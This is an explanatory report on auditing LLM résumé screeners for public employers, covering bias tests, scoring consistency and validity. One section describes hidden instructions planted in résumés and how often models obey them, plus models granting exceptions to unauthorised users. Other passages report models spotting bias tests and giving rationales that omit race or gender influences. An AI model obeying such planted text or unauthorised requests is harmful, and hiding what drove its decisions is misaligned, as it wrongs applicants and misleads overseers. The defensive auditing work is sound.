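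With a standard deviation of 0.2 and a gap of 0.006, which are realistic values, that comes to about 8,700 pairs. When a model answers only yes or no, each difference is 1, 0 or −1. A standard deviation of 0.2 then means swapping the name changes the answer for about 4% of applications, and a gap of 0.006 means one group gets a yes 0.6 percentage points more often.

Testing each application under both a White name and a Black name greatly reduces the number of applications the auditor needs. If she instead gave White names to one set of applications and Black names to a different set, and about half of all applications passed, she would need roughly 109,000 in each set to detect the same gap, because differences between the applicants would obscure the effect of the names.

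A small agency with too few applicants to measure its selection rates can still run this test, because it can make more pairs from the files it has. But pairs made from the same résumé tend to give similar results, so a thousand versions of forty résumés provide much less information than a thousand different résumés. The auditor therefore has to treat each original file as a cluster in the analysis. With 800 files and one pair from each, the smallest gap an auditor could reliably detect would be about two points.

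### Teaching applications in Texas

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, ran the experiment on applications for public jobs. They obtained 1,373 applications for teaching posts in a large Texas school district through a public-records request. They kept the 801 that included both a résumé and a recorded video interview, and used software to transcribe the interviews. About two-thirds of these applicants were women; 45% were Black, 39% White and 10% Hispanic. As far as the researchers knew, the district did not use algorithms to evaluate anyone.

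Changing only the name in a real file can leave contradictions, such as a "Mr." whose file still refers to "her work". The researchers therefore removed names, titles, pronouns and colleges, and blanked out references to spouses, parenthood and ethnic background. They then wrote eight versions of each file, one for each combination of four races (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White) and two genders. For each group, they picked the twenty most typical pairs of first and last names from North Carolina voter records. Every version listed one of three large, diverse Texas universities, chosen at random, so that the college would not indicate the applicant's race or gender. As a check, they asked the models to state each applicant's race and gender, and in most cases more than 90% of the answers matched the intended ones.

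*Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025) covers eleven models. The researchers first tested eight, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, and extended the work before publication. The prompt described a teacher's duties and asked for a one-paragraph summary of the applicant's strengths and weaknesses. The model then had to give ratings from 1 to 5 for professionalism, experience, fit and whether the district should hire the person. The analysis used the hiring rating.

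The models rated women slightly higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates slightly higher than White ones. The average gaps were at most roughly 0.2 standard deviations, and the racial gaps were smaller in Mistral's models. In the *Supplemental Material for "Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities"*, Gaebler and colleagues convert these gaps into hiring rates. The rates differed by a few percentage points, and the differences were largest when only candidates with the highest ratings would pass, which matters to an agency that interviews only its top scorers.

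Mixtral 8x7B gave no usable rating for about a quarter of the applications, and this happened 6.3 percentage points more often for Asian versions than for White ones. An agency whose software dropped unrated applications without flagging them would screen out Asian applicants at a higher rate than White ones, and average scores would not show the disparity.

The researchers then tested variations of the set-up on GPT-3.5. They reworded the prompt by translating it into another language and back. They left out the summary, then the interview. They also moved the job to a mostly White district in West Virginia, in case the model was matching teachers to the Texas district's diverse pupils. The gaps varied modestly, but the pattern remained. The researchers suspect that it comes from post-training, the later stage in which developers correct a model's behaviour, but the experiment didn't test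 this. In the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, the team cautions against treating higher ratings for women and minorities as a cure for discrimination, since Title VII also protects White men.

### Fourteen models, 2023 to 2026

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) compared a wider range of models in June 2026. It followed a field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who had sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies and found that applicants with distinctively White names got callbacks 1.6 percentage points more often. For each of 6,006 real entry-level job postings, Gao and colleagues invented four pairs of candidates, identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name, for a total of 24,024 pairs per model. They gave the model the employer,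 job title, location and date of the posting, followed by the candidate's profile, and required a one-word answer on whether to call the person.

In the table, positive numbers are percentage-point gaps in favour of White or male candidates, and negative numbers are gaps in favour of Black or female candidates. An asterisk marks gaps that chance could explain.

| Model | Released | White minus Black | Men minus women |
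|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35* | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14* | +0.11* |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

OpenAI's models favoured White candidates in 2023, slightly favoured Black candidates in 2024, and showed no detectable gap in 2026. Gao and colleagues think that developers first overcorrected for the bias in their training text and then became better at correcting it. That is plausible for OpenAI, but the panel contains only one model from 2023. The newest model in the panel, GLM-5.1, has a larger racial gap than GPT-4o-mini had two years earlier, so a recent release date is weak evidence that a model is less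 biased.

Most of these gaps are too small to fail the four-fifths rule. The exception is Claude 3 Haiku, which approved about a quarter of candidates and favoured women by 5.8 points, for an impact ratio of roughly 0.79. The smaller gaps still matter because no employer could defend a preference for certain names as job-related.

The average gap can also be near zero when a model gives the two candidates different answers in many pairs. GPT-5.4-mini did so in 1,775 pairs, about 7% of the total, but the differences nearly cancelled out. Some of them may come from instability unrelated to the names, which the auditor could check by submitting the same application twice under the same name.

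Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found much the same with Indian surnames. They tested whether four openly available models scored applicants differently when the surname belonged to one of India's constitutionally protected castes and tribes. They detected no overall effect, but one model scored the same weakened résumé for a surgeon's job at 30 with a protected-group surname and 70 with a different surname. Another model scored a legal résumé 23 points higher with the protected-group surname. Roy and colleagues picked these cases afterwards, so the cases show how large a single difference can be but not how common such differences are.

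### Race and gender together

Separate figures for race and gender can miss a disadvantage specific to one combination of the two. An, Huang and colleagues tested for this in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), and later extended the work to five models and about 361,000 invented résumés. They assigned education, experience and skills at random and had each model score the résumés out of 100. Their VoxDev article, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), reports that all five models favoured women and most of them penalised Black men.

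An auditor who compares races without separating men from women could easily overlook a penalty on Black men. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, scored Black women 0.38 points higher than White men with the same qualifications, White women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower. If the four groups are of equal size, Black applicants as a whole score only about 0.07 points below White applicants, less than a quarter of the penalty on Black men.

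These amounts are tiny on a scale of 100 and matter only near a cut-off. If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants, the chance of advancing would rise by 1.7 percentage points for Black women and 1.4 for White women, and fall by 1.4 for Black men. An auditor should therefore report results for every combination of race and gender, at the cut-off the agency actually uses. This takes more pairs, because each extra comparison adds another chance of a false alarm.

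### Why the studies disagree

All three experiments tested GPT-3.5, with different results. It favoured women and minority candidates for the Texas teaching jobs, favoured women but penalised Black men in the work by An and colleagues, and favoured White candidates and men in the 2026 audit. OpenAI released several versions under that name, which may account for part of the difference. The tasks also differed greatly. One prompt supplied a full application with an interview transcript, another a résumé with randomly assigned qualifications, and the third little more than a job title and a short profile.

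Some of the most widely quoted results come from embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar two texts are. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) used three of these models to rank 554 résumés by their similarity to each job description, without asking a model to evaluate them. They then examined which names appeared in the top 10%. In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025), they report that White-associated names did better in 85.1% of their tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%. Black men's names never did better than White men's.

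The 85.1% is the share of tests in which White names came out ahead, and it does not measure by how much. The White names were about 5.5 times as common in ordinary text as the Black men's names, because the researchers wanted to match the population, so some of the effect may come from how familiar a name is. The result is still relevant to agencies whose software searches or matches résumés in this way, but it does not predict how a current chat model will score an application.

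The measured bias also depends on what the model is asked to decide. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, gave models from 2023 and 2024 the same résumés under different names or pronouns. Across the models, women were about 14% more likely to get a job offer than men with the same résumé, and most models also rated women better qualified. Yet most models recommended lower pay for women, by less than three cents on the dollar overall. An audit that tested only interview recommendations would have missed the pay gap. Bias can also vary with the type of job. Wang and Wu (2024), in *JobFair*, found that seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry, most of all in healthcare.

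The wording of a job posting can change whether women or men score higher. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), Kitahara and Yamaguchi, who work at a recruitment company, asked six small models to rate from 1 to 10 how well a job suited a candidate. When the postings used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", women scored 6.72 and men 6.85. With words such as "collaborative" and "supportive", women scored 7.53 and men 7.11. The two sets of postings also had different job titles, but most of the difference in women's scores between the sets remained when the researchers showed the models only the descriptions.

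For race, Kitahara and Yamaguchi compared postings that welcomed under-represented applicants with postings for the same jobs that asked for polish and "seamless cultural fit". Black candidates scored 8.45 under the first kind and 6.25 under the second, while White candidates scored 7.16 and 6.16. Black candidates therefore lost almost all of a 1.3-point lead but still scored no lower than White candidates, which is a more exact description than Kitahara and Yamaguchi's "penalty" on non-White candidates. Public employers often include an equal-opportunity statement in their announcements, so an auditor who tests with only the job title may miss a gap that the full text produces.

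Kitahara and Yamaguchi also stated each candidate's race and gender outright, which real résumés seldom do. The labels had a large effect when the models played job-seekers instead. Exclusionary wording lowered interest in the job by 0.73 points when no race was given and by 1.60 points for candidates labelled Black. Labels help auditors find out whether a model can be biased at all, but to estimate the effect on real applicants, auditors need the weaker signals in their files.

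Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, investigated whether audit design produces some of the disagreement between audits. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated candidates singly, answered yes or no, or ranked four at a time. None of the 36 comparisons planned in advance showed a reliable racial difference after correction for multiple comparisons. In hiring, Black names received ratings about 0.05 points higher on a five-point scale, close to the limit of what the experiment could detect, and yes-or-no decisions differed by 0.2 percentage points.

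Their ranking test exposed a weakness in the usual method. When the four candidates had identical applications and different names, the models ranked them as tied every time, but they did the same when the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When asked the purpose of such a request, the models usually identified it as a bias test. A tie between identical applications therefore doesn't show how a model treats names when the applications differ. In a better version, Vohra and Ravikiran mixed applications of different quality and rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at each level. The models mentioned unprompted that this was a bias test only 2% of the time.

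The researchers also added artificial disparities to some of the results to test whether their analysis would detect them. It estimated a disparity of half a rank position almost exactly, but could not reliably detect one of a tenth of a position. An agency that reads "no bias found" in a vendor's report should ask how large a bias the test could have detected.

### Attempts to reduce the gap

Removing names is the easiest fix, but other details can still reveal an applicant's race or gender. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs from the Texas files and found that a simple statistical model could still predict applicants' race and gender accurately. Impact ratios for the real applicants also hardly changed. A screener that strips names would get a perfect result on a name-swap test even if the model reacts to the details that remain.

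*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested one of those remaining signs. The study added membership of a college alumni network to anonymous résumés. The college was either a historically Black institution (Howard or Morehouse) or one of two others in the same cities and of broadly similar standing (Georgetown or Emory). When the prompt included a company's description of its culture, the models favoured the candidates from the historically Black institutions. Removing colleges as well would eliminate this sign, but an agency that keeps removing details will at some point delete qualifications.

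Earlier researchers had reported that a short instruction to ignore race and gender nearly eliminated the gaps. Karvonen and Marks found the same with simple prompts, then made the prompts more like a real employer's by adding a company's name, location and culture, as described on its careers page. They used 111 real résumés from information technology and four anti-bias instructions. With the more realistic prompts, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently in favour of Black and female candidates. In one model, Mistral Small, the racial gap rose from 2 points to 11. The gap remained after they removed the company's language about diversity.

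Asking the models to reason before answering removed the racial gap at first, but the gap returned when the prompt said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Public agencies with many applicants are likely to write similar instructions. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which changing the candidate's race or gender changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, and none of the model's written explanations mentioned either. An official who reads the model's rationale for a rejection will probably find that it sounds reasonable, even if race or gender affected the decision.

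Other experiments with less elaborate prompts also give little support to this fix. In the Texas experiment, an instruction to follow the EEOC's guidance barely changed the gaps, and Gerszberg and colleagues found that a statement about fairness and diversity did not consistently reduce bias. Newer models may respond better. Vohra and Ravikiran found almost no racial gaps, but this doesn't settle the question because they used deliberately short prompts, and Karvonen and Marks also saw little bias with short prompts.

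**Editing the model's internal representations.** As a model reads a text, it represents it internally as long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks looked for the part of these numbers that varies with race or gender. They fed the model invented scenarios that differed only in the person's group, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. After some rescaling, this gives a direction $u$ in the space of activations. They then adjusted every activation $v$ as the model read a résumé:

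$$v' = v - (\langle v, u\rangle - b)\,u$$

Here $\langle v, u\rangle$ measures how far the activation lies along the direction, and $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups. The adjustment sets this value to $b$ for every applicant and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, so the model has less information about which group an applicant belongs to.

This still worked with the realistic prompts, even though the researchers had found the direction using simple invented scenarios. The gaps, including those caused by college names, fell below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1 point. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. According to Karvonen and Marks, an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan removed only about half the bias and worked poorly when the prompt changed.

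The evidence for editing is stronger than for the other two fixes, but it covers only four openly available models, two races and two genders, and prompts that mostly lacked a full job description. Editing requires access to the model's internals, so an agency that rents a commercial model would depend on the developer to do it. Courts have not considered whether neutralising race inside a model is a race-conscious step of the kind *Ricci* limits. An edited model also needs to be tested again for whether it still picks good candidates, because a score on a general knowledge test is weak evidence of that.

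### What the method cannot show

A name-swap test cannot detect the effect of any trait that differs between groups but stays the same in both versions of a résumé. Much of disparate-impact law concerns such effects. For example, the county discussed earlier tells its model to deduct points for gaps in employment. Changing the name on a résumé from Greg to Emily leaves the gap in place, so both versions lose the same points and the experiment finds no bias. Women may still pass at 70% of the men's rate if more of them have taken time away from work.

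The size of a name effect does not predict selection rates among actual applicants. In the Texas data, GPT-3.5 gave its highest rating to Black and Hispanic applicants more often than to White applicants, but when Gaebler and colleagues lowered the cut-off by one point, White applicants passed more often. The estimates were imprecise, and the groups may have differed in their qualifications as well as in how the model treated them. Separating those explanations requires both the name-swap experiment and the hiring records.

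Names are also an imperfect signal of race. They can hint at social class, and a model may react differently to a distinctively Black name than to a common name that belongs to a Black applicant. Names reveal little about disability or veteran status, so an agency has to test for those by changing other parts of the file. If a model gives Emily 80 and Greg 76, the experiment shows that at least one score is wrong, but only evidence about the work itself could show which.

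## Tests of consistency and resistance to manipulation

Besides names, auditors can vary other details that should not affect a score, such as the order of applicants, the software used to polish a résumé, or text invisible to a human reader. The simplest test is to score the same application again without changing it.

### Repeated scoring

When an LLM scores the same application many times, the scores usually vary around an average. Test specialists call the long-run average the true score, although it may not accurately measure the applicant. The standard deviation of the scores is the scoring error.

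Suppose an applicant has a true score of 71, the cut-off is 70, and the scoring error is 3 points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of failing on a single run is

$$P(\text{fail}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{70-71}{3}\right) = \Phi(-0.33) \approx 0.37$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given point. Two runs would disagree about this applicant 47% of the time. Averaging $k$ independent runs divides the error by $\sqrt{k}$, which helps, but slowly for people near the cut-off.

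| True score | Chance of failing, one run | Average of 4 runs | Average of 9 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 | 63% | 75% | 84% |
| 71 | 37% | 25% | 16% |
| 73 | 16% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 76 | 2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Published studies often report the intraclass correlation (ICC) instead. This is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications, as opposed to differences between runs. An auditor can convert it back into points:

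$$\text{scoring error} = SD \times \sqrt{1 - ICC}$$

If applicants' scores have a standard deviation of 10 and the ICC is 0.91, the error is 3 points, as in the example above. Researchers conventionally call an ICC of 0.90 or more "excellent", so a tool rated excellent can still fail the applicant with a true score of 71 more than a third of the time.

*Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) tested the consistency of 13 models on eight public AI platforms, counting fast and slow versions as separate models. Each model scored the same invented résumés three times in fresh sessions. Three models had an excellent intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) and most of the rest had a good one, but Grok's fast version and the slow version of Mistral's LeChat were poor. Scores also shifted detectably between rounds in 13 of 39 combinations of model and job, compared with about two expected by chance.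 Gemini's slow version had an excellent ICC, yet its scores for one unqualified applicant dropped by 9.1 points. The résumés ranged from highly qualified to plainly unqualified, which makes a high ICC easier to reach than among applicants of similar quality.

In studies of other scoring tasks, too, overall scores were more consistent than individual results. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), the most stable model had an intraclass correlation of 0.992 for scores averaged over several runs, but two runs gave an answer exactly the same score only 72% of the time. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) examined an LLM that judged chatbots' responses. An identical rerun moved the total score by about a point but changed 21.2% of the individual outcomes. An agency should therefore ask for the flip rate at the cut-off it will use, which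 is the share of applications that change between pass and fail on a rerun.

Part of the variation between runs comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models mark student essays and found that temperature caused between 38% and 100% of this variation, depending on the model. Setting it to zero is a sensible first step, but Vohra and Ravikiran caution that this doesn't guarantee identical answers from a company-hosted model. It also doesn't correct inaccurate scores. Sunkavalli found that averaging repeated scores made them more stable but still less accurate than those of a second trained marker.

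Another test compares different models' judgments of the same résumés. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three LLMs reached different final judgments on 39% of résumés, so the choice of model alone can decide many applications. Agreement between models is weaker evidence of a correct judgment than it seems, because models can share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models from the same company tend to make similar errors, so checking one model's judgment against another's from the same company may add little.

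### Identical CVs on two commercial platforms

Privacy International, a campaign group, tested two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in early 2026 and published the results in July. According to its *Technical Annex* (2026), researchers signed up for free employer trials, created ten identical postings for a legal officer and ten for a technologist, and submitted the same CV to all ten postings for each job.

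According to Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, Talenteria scored ten identical applications with a legal officer's CV between 5.5 and 7.23 out of 10. Two scored below 6, the cut-off the researchers later set for automatic rejection. Manatal was more consistent with a technologist's own CV, scoring it 28% in eight of ten cases, but it gave an AI-written version both 55% and 78%. Talenteria's AI interviewer also scored the same scripted answers from the legal officer between 4.9 and 6.0.

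Some of the faults probably lay in the software surrounding the model. When the researchers turned on the rejection rule, Talenteria rejected two technologists with scores of 2.83 but not others with the same score. Testing the model alone would have missed this, which is a good reason to test the whole system.

In its reply, Talenteria (2026) accepted that scores may vary but noted that qualified people also weigh the same CV differently. This is a fair point, and an agency can check it by having its own specialists score the test applications twice. The experiment used only two people's CVs and trial accounts, so it shows that large differences can occur but not how often they affect real applicants.

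### Why random error matters under merit rules

A merit system is supposed to treat equal applications equally. Random error breaks that rule even if it favours no group. An impact ratio won't reveal such error, because even a lottery would have a ratio close to 1.

Random scoring error can cancel out veterans' preference. If a veteran and a non-veteran have the same true score, and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 4.2 points. The non-veteran would then rank higher about 12% of the time, even after the veteran receives five preference points.

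Reconsidering rejected applicants can add another inequality. If an agency reruns the model for anyone who complains, the applicant with a true score of 71 has a 63% chance of passing the second time, while an equally good applicant who didn't complain stays rejected. A fairer procedure would score everyone near the cut-off several times from the start, or send them all to a specialist.

### The form of the answer and the order of applicants

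In their November 2026 audit, Roy and colleagues tested whether LLM screeners were ready to deploy. They wrote a baseline résumé for each of 14 jobs in India and edited each one to remove up to three required qualifications or add up to three preferred ones. This gave 210 résumés. Four openly available models (MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B) evaluated every résumé 20 times at temperature zero. The researchers compared six ways of asking for a judgment, including yes-or-no decisions, scores out of 100, checklists and rankings.

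Scores reflected missing qualifications much better than yes-or-no decisions did. When a résumé lost three required qualifications, every model's average score fell in at least 13 of the 14 jobs. But Nemotron shortlisted the weaker résumé less often in only two jobs, and MiniMax in five. For a software engineering job, MiniMax's average score dropped from 72.0 to 59.5, but it still shortlisted the applicant every time. Checklists didn't reliably fix the problem, since the models detected removed evidence between 26% and 87% of the time. An agency that uses a model to check minimum qualifications needs to test it on applicants who lack them.

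The same score also corresponded to different decisions depending on the model. The cut-off that best matched a model's own yes-or-no decisions was 53 for MiniMax, 56 for Nemotron and 73 for the other two, so an agency can't carry a cut-off from one model to another.

When the models compared two résumés, all four picked the stronger one more often if it came second. The difference was 58% for Nemotron and 45% for DeepSeek, and both picked the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. In groups of four, the strongest résumé did best when it was listed last.

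Other studies find that models favor whoever is listed first. In Vohra and Ravikiran's experiment, being listed first of four candidates improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions, about as much as the largest demographic effect. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), which did not concern hiring, found that the preference for early options grew as the list got longer. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) had already found that changing the order of candidates markedly changed the choices of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

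Because the direction of the order effect varies with the model and the task, an agency can't correct for it by adding a fixed number of points. It can instead score applicants one at a time, or repeat the comparison in several random orders and combine the results. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) describes the second method as substantially improving rankings. If the software lists applicants by surname or time of application, keeping that order is risky because the same people would gain or lose in every comparison.

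### Preference for AI-written applications

Privacy International also had ChatGPT write a CV for each of its two test applicants. Both platforms scored these above the applicants' own CVs, even though the AI versions contained unfilled placeholders for a degree or dissertation topic. The AI versions may have scored higher because they shared more words with the job posting, rather than because the platforms prefer AI writing. ChatGPT had the posting to work from, while the applicants' own CVs were bare-bones lists of education and work. Talenteria gave much the same explanation.

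Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, separated the two explanations better. They took 2,245 résumés that people had written before LLMs were common, removed the opening summary, and had several models write a new one from the rest of the résumé. They then gave each model its own summary and the human one, without labels, and had it choose the stronger.

After statistical controls for writing quality, the larger models still favoured their own summaries over human-written ones by 67 to 82 percentage points. At the top of that range, GPT-4o would choose its own version about 91% of the time and the human version 9%. Three models that the researchers checked against human judges preferred their own text even where the judges thought the human summary was better written. The preference was weaker but generally persisted when the models only polished the applicant's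 existing summary.

GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own, so "self-preference" may not be quite the right term. A general preference for the style of capable LLMs would explain that result better. Either way, applicants who write their own summaries are at a disadvantage. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the screening model to write their summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written summaries. The gap was widest in fields such as sales and accounting.

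Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. Telling the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text reduced the bias from 79 to 30 points for Llama 3.3, but only from 82 to 61 for GPT-4o. Letting two very small models vote alongside the main one reduced it to between 23 and 30 points for all three main models tested. But the small models then cast two of the three votes, so an agency would have to check that the panel still identifies good applicants. The tested models were from 2024, and the size of the effect may differ in current ones.

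A public employer has little reason to reward this style unless the job involves writing. Banning AI help would be hard to enforce and would not help honest applicants if others ignored the ban. Scoring specific facts, such as years of budget work, makes the style of a summary matter less.

### Hidden text in résumés

Some applicants add text to their résumés that screening software reads but a human reader doesn't see. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found such text in about 1% of 196,682 real résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ. At that rate, Hawai‘i's backlog of 5,500 applications would contain about 55 cases. More than 90% of the hidden passages in the study contained only content such as extra skills or experience, and the rest included instructions to the model.

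The study measured how common hidden instructions are, and Roy and colleagues tested whether they work. Without protection, three of their four models frequently followed instructions placed in a résumé. Telling the model to treat the résumé only as evidence, and marking where the applicant's text begins and ends, helped a great deal. Across the audit, effective protection reduced compliance from about 96% to below 6%, but Nemotron kept following the instructions under a defence that worked well for the other models.

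These defences do little against the more common practice of hiding a false list of skills in a résumé, because the list is not an instruction and a model that treats the résumé as evidence will count it. Zhang and colleagues therefore built a detector that compares an image of the page with the text the software extracts from it. A second detector looks for visual signs of concealment, then uses an LLM to judge whether the concealment looks deliberate. Ordinary formatting can also produce invisible text, so an agency should have a person examine a flagged file before treating its author as dishonest.

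Manipulation can also come from inside the agency. Roy and colleagues had a user who lacked the authority to make exceptions ask models to waive a requirement and shortlist someone. The models complied 65% of the time without rules about who could do this, 6% with such rules, and about 1% when the software also marked the user's words as a request. In a merit system, where officials may not do favours for friends, the software itself should block unauthorised exceptions and record authorised ones.

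### When the model changes

An audit describes the version of the system that the auditor tested. Talenteria told Privacy International that it had since moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 generation to the GPT-5 family and changed how it derives scoring criteria from a job description. Talenteria releases a new version about once a month and said that the trial results might no longer apply. This defence is reasonable, but favourable audit results might also no longer apply after such changes.

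Sunkavalli measured how changing a model's version affected the scores it gave 977 Brazilian student essays, marked out of 1,000. Each of the five version changes shifted the average score by between 19 and 133 points. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 raised it by 45 points, and moving to 4.6 then lowered it by 133. A similar drop on a 100-point hiring scale would take an applicant from 80 to about 67. Résumé scores may shift by different amounts, but an agency that kept its old cut-off after such a change would be using a different selection procedure.

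Some common statistics, such as correlation, wouldn't reveal that one model marks more strictly than another. All twelve models' scores had correlations of 0.47 to 0.56 with human marks, even though the strictest model marked 219 points lower on average than the most lenient. Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together and ignores whether one set is lower throughout. Evidence about bias can also become outdated, since Gao and colleagues found that the direction of racial gaps changed between generations of models.

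An agency can ask the vendor to use the same model version throughout a competition. This may not always be possible, as one model became unavailable partway through Sunkavalli's study. If the version changes after some people have applied, the agency should rescore everyone with the new one so that all scores on the list are comparable.

### Checks an agency can run itself

An agency can run the following checks without access to the model's internals or the vendor's help, as long as it can create a test posting and the contract allows testing. Test applications should stay out of real applicant records.

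- Score a set of test applications ten times each, including many near the cut-off, and record the scoring error and the flip rate.
- Save the same résumé in another file format or rearrange its sections. Webster cites an earlier audit of two personality-prediction tools in which the file format affected the results.
- Remove a required qualification and see whether the applicant still passes.
- Submit the same facts in plain wording and in AI-polished wording, without letting the AI add anything.
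- If the tool ranks people against each other, change the order of the list.
- Compare what a résumé shows on the page with the text the system extracted.

The agency should compare each result with those from unchanged reruns of the test, because random variation between runs can look like an effect of the file format or the wording.

To detect a change of model, an agency can keep a fixed set of test applications and rescore them before each competition and after every announced update. In Sunkavalli's study, rescoring 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, while detecting the smallest change took about 100 essays. An agency can calculate how many applications it needs with the formula for name-swap pairs. If the difference between an application's old and new scores has a standard deviation of 4 points, rescoring 32 applications will detect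 an average shift of 2 points about 80% of the time. Detecting a shift of 1 point equally often takes 126 applications.

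## Whether the scores predict job performance

Consistent scores are useful to an agency only if people who score higher do the job better. The Uniform Guidelines recognise criterion, content and construct validity as evidence of this. Most psychologists now treat these three as different ways to support one claim about what a score means, and an employer can combine them.

### Criterion, content and construct evidence

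Criterion validity is the correlation between scores and a later measure of the work, such as supervisors' ratings or the share of cases an employee gets wrong. It is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly. To measure it for an LLM, an agency needs scores from one version of the model under one set of instructions, and performance data on the same people from someone who hasn't seen those scores. It suits LLMs well because nobody has to explain how the model arrived at a score.

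Content validity depends on the match between the procedure and the job. Experts break the job into tasks, and the employer shows that the procedure samples the important ones, as a typing test does for a typist. An agency could defend an LLM this way if the model marks answers to a realistic case problem against a scoring guide and someone checks that it follows the guide. The Guidelines do not accept content evidence alone for traits such as judgement or leadership, because the employer would be inferring something it can't observe directly. An agency that uses an LLM to rate "leadership potential" from a résumé therefore needs other evidence.

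For construct validity, the employer must show that a score measures a particular trait and that the trait matters for the job. Scores for conscientiousness, for example, should agree with other good measures of it and not depend on how polished the applicant's prose is. LLMs tend to rate summaries written by an LLM above those written by people, so a score labelled "communication skill" may partly measure whether the applicant used a chatbot.

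The Guidelines also rule out a test's reputation, its publisher's promotional literature and customer testimonials as substitutes for evidence of validity (Code of Federal Regulations, 2016, "No Assumption of Validity"). Much of what vendors publish about screening tools falls into these categories.

### Why criterion validity is hard to measure

An agency never learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed. If it hires only people who scored above 80 out of 100, a study of its employees can compare only small differences in score, which are hard to connect with differences in performance. This problem, called range restriction, usually makes the correlation between score and performance lower among employees than it would be among all applicants.

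The standard correction uses the spread of scores in both groups. Let $r$ be the correlation among people hired, and let $U$ be the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of the people hired. The corrected correlation is

$$r_c = \frac{rU}{\sqrt{1 + r^2(U^2 - 1)}}$$

If the observed correlation is 0.20 and applicants' scores are spread 1.5 times as widely, this gives

$$r_c = \frac{0.20 \times 1.5}{\sqrt{1 + 0.04 \times 1.25}} = \frac{0.30}{1.025} \approx 0.29$$

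The formula assumes that the agency selected people on the score itself and that the relationship between score and performance is equally strong at every score level. The second assumption is hard to check because the agency has no performance data for people with lower scores.

Measures of performance are also noisy. Two supervisors who rate the same employee often disagree, and the correlation between their ratings is typically only about 0.5. If $r_{xx}$ is the reliability of the selection scores and $r_{yy}$ the reliability of the ratings, the correlation an agency can expect to observe is

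$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{r_{xx}\, r_{yy}}$$

If the model's scores have a reliability of 0.9 and the job performance ratings have a reliability of 0.5, even a perfect relationship between scores and performance would appear as a correlation of 0.67. If the reliability of the scores fell to 0.6, that correlation would be 0.55.

A researcher can reasonably correct for noise in supervisors' ratings, because the agency cares about real performance and not about a supervisor's opinion on one day. Correcting for noise in the model's scores would be misleading, because the agency has to rank applicants with the scores it gets.

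Together, the two legitimate corrections can double the correlation. An observed correlation of 0.20 becomes about 0.40 after adjustment for range restriction and for ratings with a reliability of 0.5. An agency that reads a vendor's validity report should therefore ask for the uncorrected figure and the source of each number used in the corrections.

### Benchmarks and the dispute over corrections

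Personnel psychologists argue about these corrections because the accepted figures for every common hiring method depend on them. An employer can score applicants and later measure how they perform, which is a predictive study, or test current employees and compare their scores with their performance, which is a concurrent study. Range restriction should be milder in a concurrent study because the employer didn't use the test to hire those employees.

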